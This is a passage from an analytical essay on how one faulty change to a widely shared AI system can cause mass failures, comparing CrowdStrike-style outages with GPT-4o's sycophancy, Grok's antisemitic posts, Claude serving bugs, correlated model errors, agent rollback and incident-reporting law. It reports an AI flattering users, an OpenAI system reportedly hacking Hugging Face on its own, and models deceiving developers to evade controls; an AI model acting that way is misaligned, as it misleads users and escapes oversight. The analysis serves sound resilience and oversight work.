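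Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that the disruption at the NSA lasted three days and that the agency was running almost normally by 20 November. While engineers worked on the problem, the agency staggered its employees' arrival times, because logging in put the most strain on the network. Google's programs should have spread out their load in a similar way, but automatically, after their crash. A source told Matishak that the agency's classified national security work continued.

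Cloudflare had a similar failure on 5 December 2025, only weeks after its November outage. Engineers were changing its filters to protect customers from a newly published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They turned off an internal testing program through a system that sends settings to the whole network within seconds, without trying them on a small part of it first. The change triggered an old mistake in the code, and about 28 percent of Cloudflare's traffic failed for 25 minutes.

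More patches mean more chances of a mistake. If each has a 1 percent chance of stopping an important system, an organisation that installs 50 a year has a 39 percent chance of at least one such failure. With 200 patches the chance is 87 percent:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39 and 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

This is a reason to test each patch on a few computers first, but AI can also make waiting more dangerous. Once a company publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who has not installed it. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that criminals were using AI to do this. They also quote Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who said AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them.

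Suppose a patch has a 1 percent chance of stopping a server, an unpatched server has a 0.01 percent chance per hour of a successful attack, and an attack does ten times as much harm as an outage. If a trial on other computers would reveal any fault, the longest delay worth accepting is:

0.01 ÷ (0.0001 × 10) = 10 hours

If AI made attacks ten times as likely, the longest worthwhile delay would fall to one hour. A one-hour trial could still reveal a server that fails to restart, as happened at the NSA, but it probably wouldn't reveal a defect like Microsoft's, which appeared only after months and under an unusual load. The trial would also have to start at once, so test computers would need to be ready and staff available to install the patch.

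Organisations can shorten the trial without skipping it. A hospital with two records servers could patch the spare, restart it and run it under realistic load before patching the main one. If the spare fails, the main server still works, and the hospital can limit outside access to it while technicians find the cause.

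## How one change to a widely used AI system can fail everywhere at once

Most people use AI chatbots that run on the provider's servers, so one faulty change there can affect all of that provider's users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI made such a change in April 2025, according to the company's statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An AI company can make a mistake similar to CrowdStrike's if it sends a change to everyone after tests that could not reveal the fault.

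A company can change three parts of its chatbot. The model is a very large set of numbers that determines how likely each possible next word is, and the company adjusts these numbers by training. The system prompt is a set of instructions, in ordinary language, that the company adds to every conversation. The serving software sends each request to a suitable computer, runs the model there and selects the words of the reply. In 2025, faults occurred in an OpenAI model, xAI's system prompt and Anthropic's serving software, and all three companies published explanations.

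### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This excessive agreement is called sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. In one stage, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

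Suppose a user wants to quit a job in anger. The main signal scores a candid reply 8 and a flattering one 5, while user ratings would score them 4 and 9. If the main signal makes up 90 percent of the total score, the candid reply wins by 7.6 to 5.4. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6, and training makes flattery more common.

OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of users first, a precaution CrowdStrike did not take with its rules. These users seemed to like it, but their approval was a poor way to detect the fault, which was that the model pleased people too much. A larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users'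 reactions instead.

OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, and by Sunday, 27 April, it knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new problems. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the fault and five to remove it completely.

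### xAI's instructions to Grok

People on the social network X can question Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, by tagging its account in a post. On 8 July 2025 the account posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code that prepared requests for the Grok account, without changing the model. The update accidentally added a set of old instructions. xAI (2025) tested individual lines and found three that caused the trouble. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. When a discussion already contained hate speech, Grok continued in the same style.

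Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. That explains only some of the posts. Engadget reported that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without any prompting.

Before connecting a new model to the Grok account, xAI tests the model alone and then together with its instructions. The company did not say whether it ran these tests on the code update. If it tested only new models and deliberate changes to the instructions, an update that changed the instructions by accident would have bypassed the tests. CrowdStrike's testing had a similar gap, because the company tested new program code thoroughly but not the data the code would read.

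Staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and switched the account off at 3:13 p.m., 16 hours after the update. The fault was obvious to anyone who read the posts, but much of those 16 hours was overnight in California.

### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three separate mistakes in the software that served its Claude models in August and September 2025. These faults lasted much longer than CrowdStrike's.

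On 5 August, Anthropic's software began sending 0.8 percent of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers, and the share rose, reaching 16 percent in the worst hour. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

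On 25 August, a faulty setting on servers with Google's AI chips gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The third fault dated back to December 2024, when engineers added a workaround because the software sometimes dropped the most likely next word. They removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. But it had also been hiding a deeper error in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. Like the missing 21st value in CrowdStrike's sensor, the error did no harm until another change exposed it.

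Anthropic had run its standard tests, and it normally deployed changes to small "canary" groups first, but neither step caught the faults. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its test scores hardly changed. Each fault also had different symptoms on different kinds of chip, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes commenter Mike Hearn criticising the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. Such a test gives a clear pass or fail, so it could have been more useful than another set of general questions. But the error in the shortcut appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, so a simple test might have missed it.

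Anthropic started investigating in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began, and deployed a fix for that fault on 4 September. The fix reached the last outside platform on 18 September. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the faults.

A similar series of problems followed in spring 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a change on 26 March was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug caused it to clear the reasoning again at every later step, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two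 unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce.

| | Part that changed | Time until the company noticed | Time until it stopped the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Detection rules | About 70 minutes or less | 78 minutes |
| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions | Overnight | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Model | About 3 days | About 5 days |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Software around the model | More than a week to confirm the cause | 15 days |
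| Claude, first fault, August 2025 | Serving software | About 3 weeks | 30 days |

### Why worse answers are harder to notice than a crash

AI services also fail in ways that are easy to see. On 14 December 2025 a wrong setting caused errors in three Claude models. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) shows that the company announced an investigation at 21:31 UTC and had restored all the models 72 minutes later, by 22:43. The routing fault in August was also a mistake in how Anthropic ran its servers, but it lasted 30 days because the servers still returned answers.

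A user can rarely tell from one bad answer that anything has changed, because AI models also make mistakes when there is no fault. Suppose a fault raises the share of bad answers from 10 to 15 percent. Someone who asks 20 questions would get, on average, three bad answers instead of two. The provider handles far more conversations, but usually nobody has marked each answer right or wrong.

Providers can instead give the model questions with known answers, but a small fall in the score can easily be chance. If a model normally answers a share p of the questions correctly, then the typical random variation in its score on n questions, known as the standard error, is:

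standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A 500-question test on which an AI system normally scores 80 percent has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If a fault ruined every answer to 0.8 percent of requests, the score would drop by only 0.64 points, well within normal variation. The test would need about 15,600 questions for that drop to equal twice the standard error. If the fault affected 16 percent of requests, the score would drop by 12.8 points, and 500 questions would be enough to detect it.

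The calculation assumes that the test questions go through the same servers as users' requests. If engineers test a model on separate, healthy servers, they can't detect a routing fault, however many questions they use. Anthropic therefore planned to run quality tests continuously on its live systems and to develop tests that better distinguish working software from broken.

More test questions would not have helped OpenAI, because its tests did not measure sycophancy and its users preferred the sycophantic version. A company has to define what makes an answer worse before it can measure how often its system gives worse answers. CrowdStrike's engineers did not have this problem, because any customer would consider a crashed computer a fault.

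### Where the comparison with CrowdStrike holds

Like CrowdStrike, the supplier of an AI model can change its product for many organisations within hours, often without asking them. Developers who build on a model can often request a fixed, dated version, much as CrowdStrike's customers could stay one version behind on the sensor. But staying a version behind didn't apply to CrowdStrike's detection rules, and using a fixed version of a model doesn't prevent changes to the software that runs it. Anthropic's first fault degraded Claude Sonnet 4 even though the model itself hadn't changed.

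However, a change does not always reach everyone. The Grok fault affected only the account on X, not other services that used xAI's models. The routing fault affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service, and almost none through Google's. The 2026 faults affected Claude Code and two related products, but not developers who used the models directly. How far a fault spreads depends on which part the provider changed and which products share that part. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers gets later changes only if it installs them.

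| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | AI model on the provider's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a faulty change | Windows computers with a recent sensor that are online | Users of every product that shares the changed part |
| Whether customers can delay it | Not for detection rules | Often for a new model, rarely for serving software |
| Visible sign | Blue screen | Sometimes errors, often ordinary-looking answers |
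| What stops the fault | Withdrawing the file | Restoring the earlier version on the servers |
| Repair afterwards | By hand on many computers | None on users' computers, unless the AI has changed something there |

The biggest difference is in the repair. CrowdStrike's faulty file was on customers' computers, but a faulty AI model stays on the provider's servers. So when OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o, every user had it again without doing anything. In this respect the AI incidents are closer to the later outages at Google and Cloudflare.

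### How a shared algorithm can make decisions worse without failing

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm works as intended, whereas the older argument about software monoculture concerns what happens when something goes wrong. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a somewhat more accurate algorithm. The human evaluators make independent mistakes, but two firms that use the algorithm get the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

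Take three candidates worth 20, 10 and 0 points to a firm. Suppose a human evaluator ranks the best one first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm does so 59 percent of the time. Under one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, called the Mallows model, a firm can expect to hire someone worth this many points:

| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
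| Firm uses a human | 12.41 | 12.30 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 12.72 | 12.33 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both choose it, each expects 12.33 points, compared with 12.41 if both used human evaluators. If the algorithm underrates the best candidate, it does so for both firms, whereas a second human evaluator might notice the mistake. In this example, both firms miss the best candidate 12.9 percent of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6 percent of the time with human evaluators.

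The loss here is under 1 percent, and Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example where it is about 4 percent. The loss also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. In another standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the humans, both firms do better by sharing it.

Two papers suggest that the effect is usually modest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that firms free to choose whether to adopt a shared algorithm lose little from having the option. In its simulations, firms can also share the average of many independent estimates, which keeps much of the information that a single algorithm would lose. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

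These results are about average decisions in hiring, so they are no reason to worry less about a sudden fault in a model that many firms share. But the original theorem does show that firms sharing a tool can be worse off as a group, even when each was right to adopt it and there is no outage to make the loss obvious.

### How often different models make the same mistake

During the CrowdStrike outage, Southwest kept flying because it used a different security product. An organisation with a second AI provider would have similar protection against a fault like Grok's, since xAI's old instructions could not affect Claude or ChatGPT. It would have less protection against mistakes that models from different companies share.

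In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how common such mistakes are. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer.

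| | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 349 models | 42 percent | 13 percent |
| 71 models | 60 percent | 33 percent |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same basic design. But accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even when their makers and designs differed. If that continues, organisations that choose the best models will be choosing models with similar weaknesses.

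Kim and colleagues acknowledge that random guessing is a low baseline. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who studied separately would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts.

The team also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. In a simulation, 20 firms each used a different model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had chosen independently, only 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview at all:

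0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003

With the real models, the share was about 20 percent. Some of these applicants may simply have been unsuitable. When firms in the simulation kept making offers until they had filled their jobs, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model. This was because applicants with one offer tended to have several to choose from.

Later studies found strong correlations among newer models too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI which of two replies was better, for 400 pairs of replies. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. The same calculation that applies to backup servers gives the chance that two models with error rate p and correlation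 ρ are both wrong:

chance that both are wrong = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two models are each wrong 8 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.64 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong about 4.8 percent of the time. Checking the first model with the second would then catch only about 40 percent of the first one's mistakes, instead of 92 percent.

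The correlation between models' errors on these questions barely changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the error rates of smaller, freely available models. Hard questions that would defeat any model therefore do not seem to explain it, and the researchers did not identify the cause. The leading models shared few errors with the smaller ones, so a weaker model can sometimes be a more independent check than another leading one.

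Adding more models helps less than the correlations between pairs of models suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, compared with about 2.3 percent predicted from the pairwise correlations. Seventeen is a small number, and a few of the problems could have had wrong official answers. But no method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those problems.

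A majority vote among AI models can be less accurate than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but those that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. Weaker models in the group may also have lowered the vote's accuracy.

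Different AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is rough because the people answered different questions, and questions with surprising outcomes raise the correlation by making nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

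None of these studies measured a sudden failure. They show that models from different companies have similar, persistent weaknesses, which could cause a sudden failure if a rare kind of question became common. A faulty update wouldn't be the cause, so companies would have nothing to roll back.

### What a rollback does not undo

For a chatbot that only answers questions, central control is an advantage. OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery within hours of recognising the problem, and xAI switched off the Grok account. Users can also leave, and Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users of Claude Code said they had cancelled their subscriptions over its faults that spring. A person can open another chatbot in a minute, but a company that has built a product around one model first has to test the replacement. If many customers moved at once, the other providers might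 also lack enough servers, much as Microsoft 365's remaining gateway servers failed on 12 November 2026 when they received traffic from the other gateway servers.

But restoring an earlier version of a model does not remove what the model has already written or undo its effects. xAI had to remove Grok's posts separately, according to CBS News. If someone quit a job in April 2025 because ChatGPT encouraged it, OpenAI's return to the old version did not give them the job back.

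The problem is larger with AI agents, models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes agents that run programs, query databases, write to permanent storage and pass tasks to other agents. It also describes the CrowdStrike outage as the work of "a single ungoverned automated agent", which is misleading because the sensor only applied rules that CrowdStrike's engineers had written. An AI agent chooses its own next step, so a fault in the model can lead to many different wrong actions.

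Claude Code is already an agent of this kind. On 10 April 2026, Anthropic fixed the fault that made it lose its reasoning, but any poor code it had written in the previous 15 days was still in its users' programs.

The amount left to correct depends on how long the fault lasts:

extra faulty actions = actions per day × increase in the share that are faulty × days until reversal

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and a fault raises the share of bad ones from 1 to 2 percent. The fault causes about 540 extra bad actions if the provider reverses it after 78 minutes, and 150,000 if the provider takes 15 days. A fault that is hard to notice can therefore do more damage than a much worse but obvious one, because it runs longer before anyone stops it.

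Later actions can also build on earlier ones. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) examines AI agents that trade in the same financial market, where each agent's trades change the conditions the others respond to. If similar agents all sell by mistake, the price falls, which may lead them to sell more. Restoring the model would stop new mistakes of this kind, but it would not reverse the trades already made.

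Such mistakes would also be harder to find than crashed computers. After 15 days of the agent fault in this example, the 150,000 extra bad actions would be among 15 million actions, most of them correct, and many of the bad ones would look like correct ones.

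## What recovery from a similar AI incident would require

Recovery from a faulty update to an AI agent would have the same stages as the 2024 recovery. Someone would have to notice the fault, find its source, stop it and undo what it did, while others kept essential services running.

| Stage | Who has to act | Access they need | What existed in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Provider, with reports from customers | Samples of the agent's real actions | Providers' own tests, which missed faults in Claude for weeks in 2025 |
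| Find its source | Provider's engineers | Records of which version took each action | Trial releases to small groups, and each company's own logs |
| Stop it | Provider or customer, sometimes a regulator | A switch for each function, control of the agent's passwords | Rollback on the provider's servers |
| Undo its actions | Customers, with the provider's help | Logs, backups, contacts at other organisations | Ordinary backups and refunds, and research proposals for agents |
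| Keep services running | Customers and other providers | Written procedures, trained staff, a second agent | Rival AI providers, and whatever manual procedures each customer has kept |

### Noticing the fault and finding its source

Suppose 10,000 organisations each use one copy of the same AI agent. It takes 50 actions an hour, such as changing a customer's record, sending an email or paying an invoice. A faulty update reaches every copy at once, and the provider stops it after 78 minutes, or 1.3 hours, as CrowdStrike did:

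10,000 organisations × 50 actions per hour × 1.3 hours = 650,000 actions

Each organisation has only 65 of these actions. If the fault doubles the agent's error rate from 1 percent to 2 percent, the average organisation would have 1.3 wrong actions during the fault instead of 0.65. About a quarter would have none, and no customer could tell from its own records that the error rate had risen.

The provider could detect the problem if someone was checking, because the total across all customers would rise from 6,500 wrong actions to 13,000. If staff checked a random sample of 1,000 actions every hour, they would find about 20 wrong ones instead of the usual 10. If the error rate had not changed, only about one sample in 300 would contain 20 or more. At two minutes per action, the checks would keep 33 people busy around the clock. A large provider could afford that, but it would also need customers'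 permission to read what their agents had done. Privacy rules slowed Anthropic's engineers in 2025 for this reason.

Counting complaints, or the times customers reverse something the agent did, takes much less work, but it is slower because a person has to discover the mistake first.

*AIR* (2026) describes a system that checks each of an AI agent's actions as it happens, inside the agent's working loop. After every step, the system compares the state of the agent's surroundings with a list of rules. If this check finds a problem, the agent stops the harm, restores a safe state and abandons the task. The agent then helps write a new rule that blocks similar plans in later tasks.

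This could cut the response time to seconds for a mistake that someone has foreseen. But the agent carries out the remedy itself, and it might also do that badly if the fault is in its own model. A separate program with a few fixed instructions, such as one that blocks any payment above a set amount, would be safer for the most important checks.

To find the source of the mistakes, the provider's engineers need to know which versions of the model, the instructions and the serving software produced each wrong action. If the mistakes come mostly from one version, the engineers can find the source quickly. A staged rollout would make it easy to compare versions, but in this example everyone received the update at the same time.

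*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, recommends detailed logs that record where each piece of data came from. Customers need these logs as much as the provider does, because only customers know what their records should contain.

### Stopping the fault

Once the provider knows which change caused the incident, it can restore the previous version on its own servers. Before then, a customer can cancel the passwords and digital keys the agent uses to access its email, payment and records systems, provided it has kept a list of them.

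Stopping an AI agent suddenly can cause new mistakes. For example, an agent might have paid for a hotel room but not yet recorded the booking, so a person later books and pays for a second one. The provider or customer therefore needs a list of the tasks that were unfinished when the agent stopped.

CrowdStrike's faulty file was inert while engineers worked on it. Responders would lose that advantage if an AI system kept acting during the response. This is a practical concern because in July 2026 OpenAI's system hacked into the AI company Hugging Face "on its own", as KSL's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* describes it.

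Switching off the whole agent may also stop work it was still doing well. In November 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, showed how an operator can switch off one function and keep the rest.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets the same day, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the ban did not apply. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that freeway tests continued with trained staff behind the wheel. Rides on city streets also continued, according to Technopolis News' *California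 orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

Waymo could do this because it controls every car in its fleet and can separate freeways from other roads. Its taxis can also usually reach the same address on city streets, though more slowly. An AI provider could similarly turn off an agent's ability to make payments and delete data everywhere, while letting it continue to read documents and write drafts for people to approve. Engineers would have to build these switches before an incident, and customers would have to know which of their tasks each switch would stop.

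The Waymo case is less encouraging about speed. Six days passed between the construction incident and the pause, so deciding to pause probably took far longer than carrying it out. It was Waymo's second freeway halt of the year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Technopolis News reports that the DMV found cars kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and the steps Waymo took after similar incidents on 18 May. The DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its corrections work.

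An AI provider would have to make the same judgment before turning a repaired agent back on. More testing does not help if the tests are too generous. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports simulations of 3,000 campaigns at each of several levels of evaluator bias, with ten candidate updates per campaign. At the highest level, a simple approval rule led to harm in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns, and increasing the sample size from 5,000 to 80,000 made no difference. A stricter procedure prevented all the harm, but with small samples it often failed to recognise good updates.

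### Undoing what the agent did

The number of actions that people have to review depends on how long the fault lasts and how many actions a computer can reverse automatically:

actions left to review = organisations × actions per hour × hours × (1 − share reversed automatically)

The Grok and Claude Code faults have the two longest times in the table. The table assumes that the agents work day and night.

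| Time until the fault stops | No automatic reversal | 90 percent reversed automatically | 99 percent reversed automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 83,000 | 8,300 | 830 |
| 78 minutes | 650,000 | 65,000 | 6,500 |
| 16 hours | 8 million | 800,000 | 80,000 |
| 15 days | 180 million | 18 million | 1.8 million |

At two minutes per action, each organisation could review its own 65 actions in a little over two hours. Reviewing all 650,000 would take about 22,000 hours, or 1 percent of the 2.1 million hours that the 2024 repairs may have taken. An organisation with 100 agents would have 6,500 actions to review, which would take one person more than five weeks.

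After 15 days, even an organisation with a single agent would have 18,000 actions to review, which would take one person 15 weeks. All organisations together would need 6 million hours, almost three times the estimate for the 2024 outage. Automatic reversal cannot fully make up for a slow response. Even with 99 percent of actions reversed, a 15-day fault would leave more to review than a 78-minute fault with none reversed. If a fault is hard to notice, detecting it earlier would probably save more work than any repair tool.

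Automatic reversal can also undo correct actions, because a computer that can restore the old state usually cannot identify which actions were wrong. If 2 percent of the 650,000 actions were wrong, reversing everything would undo 637,000 correct ones. That may be acceptable for draft documents, which the agent can write again, but it would be a bad choice for a pharmacy's record of medicines that patients have already collected.

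How an organisation reverses an AI agent's action depends on the action. It can restore a database from a copy made before the update. It cannot undo a payment this way, so it needs what *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* calls a compensating transaction, such as a refund. Some actions have no remedy. The organisation can apologise for an email that revealed a patient's diagnosis, but the recipient has still read it. The paper recommends that developers identify such actions before turning on an update and control them more strictly. An agent could draft the email, for example, and a person could decide whether to send it.

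The same paper argues that engineers should have a tested rollback procedure, and that restoring old instructions is not enough. The old version may require different tools or be unable to read memories stored by the new version. A full recovery package would therefore include the earlier settings, matching tool versions and a way to convert or restore the agent's memory. CrowdStrike's customers needed none of this, since the sensor worked normally once the faulty file was gone.

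Wrong actions can also lead to others. Suppose an agent enters the wrong address for a supplier. Other agents then copy the address into orders, and a delivery company's system copies it from the orders. Correcting the first record leaves all the copies wrong. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore measures a rollback by everything that investigators have traced back to the fault, not just the first item that someone reported. If each wrong action causes half another wrong action on average, the total doubles:

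1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

The survey also advises investigators to isolate faulty data and record its origins before deleting it, because deletion can destroy the evidence of where it went. Users should be able to challenge a provider's statement that the repair is complete, because the provider can count restored servers much more easily than orders still going to the wrong address. CrowdStrike's count of sensors online had a similar limit.

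### Keeping essential services running

While the agent is off, people have to do its work or let it build up. If an agent can complete 50 actions an hour and a trained employee can complete 10, an organisation needs five employees to match the agent. The organisation probably has fewer, because agents are often used to save staff time.

Suppose an organization has two employees to cover for an AI agent during an outage. Each hour, 50 actions arrive and the employees complete 20, so 240 are waiting after eight hours. If the agent then returns and can handle 60 actions an hour, the queue shrinks by only 10 an hour and takes 24 hours to clear. Delta's crew-tracking program also struggled to clear a backlog while new changes kept arriving in 2024.

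Past outages suggest how much work would build up if nobody replaced the agent:

| Length of outage | Actions waiting per agent | Time for two employees to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| 72 minutes, as with three Claude models in December 2025 | 60 | 3 hours |
| 24 hours, as with Microsoft 365 in November 2026 | 1,200 | 60 hours |

An hour's outage is therefore a nuisance for most offices, while the backlog from a day's outage could take more than a week to clear. The organisation can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which actions are urgent. If only a fifth are, one trained person can handle the 10 urgent actions each hour and leave the rest for later.

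Whoever takes over an AI agent's work has to know how to do it. An employee who has only approved the agent's decisions for two years may have become slow at making them, and a newer colleague may never have made one. If lack of practice halves their speed, the organisation needs two people for the urgent work instead of one. It can measure the slowdown by having staff work without the agent for one morning every few months, which would also show whether anyone still has the necessary passwords and forms.

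Another fallback is an agent from a second AI provider, although its model may share some of the first one's weaknesses. The second agent needs access to the same systems, instructions that work with its model, and a current record of unfinished tasks. Giving it a small part of the everyday work would keep all three up to date and let staff compare the two agents' results.

It would also need spare capacity. Suppose three providers of equal size each use 70 percent of their servers. If one fails and its customers divide evenly between the others, each of the remaining two has to carry one and a half times its usual load:

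0.70 × 3 ÷ 2 = 1.05

The two remaining providers would need 105 percent of their servers to meet demand, so they could fail too unless they turned some customers away. They could decide beforehand to serve hospitals and emergency services first, but they would need to know which customers those were. A customer that needs guaranteed access could pay to reserve capacity.

The people making the repair may also depend on the faulty AI. Engineers may use a model to search logs and write code, and a customer's support desk may use the same one to answer calls about the outage. In 2024, some organisations could not unlock their crashed computers because the recovery keys were on servers that had also crashed. Responders could guard against a similar problem by having a model from another company and a written procedure that works without any AI. An older version of the same model would help only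 if the fault was in the new version and not in the software that runs both.

### Whom the provider has to tell

A government that hears about a fault quickly can warn other organisations that use the same model. California and the European Union both have rules on reporting serious AI incidents, but few of those rules would apply to an ordinary faulty update.

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the duty covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The law encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models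 but does not require it.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without permission, and a person dies or is injured
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely
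- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An honest mistake in an update would normally involve none of these acts. Even if the mistake cost businesses $5.4 billion, as Parametrix estimated the CrowdStrike outage did, the developer would probably not have to report it.

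The reporting system is working, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. The office's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will combine the incidents and omit names, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Other companies may therefore learn less from the summary than they did from CrowdStrike's published analysis.

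California can also go to court after an incident. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack, which its attorney general called "entirely foreseeable". The suit seeks changes to OpenAI's practices that could make a repeat less likely, but it was filed four months after the incident.

The European Union's AI Act has one reporting duty for powerful general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" systems, such as those that choose job applicants or help run critical infrastructure.

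Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They must do so "without undue delay", according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

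This comes closer to covering a fault like CrowdStrike's, because a mistake that stopped hospitals or airports could count as a disruption of critical infrastructure whatever its cause. Small errors across 10,000 offices might not count. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* says that the code leaves the criteria for reporting open.

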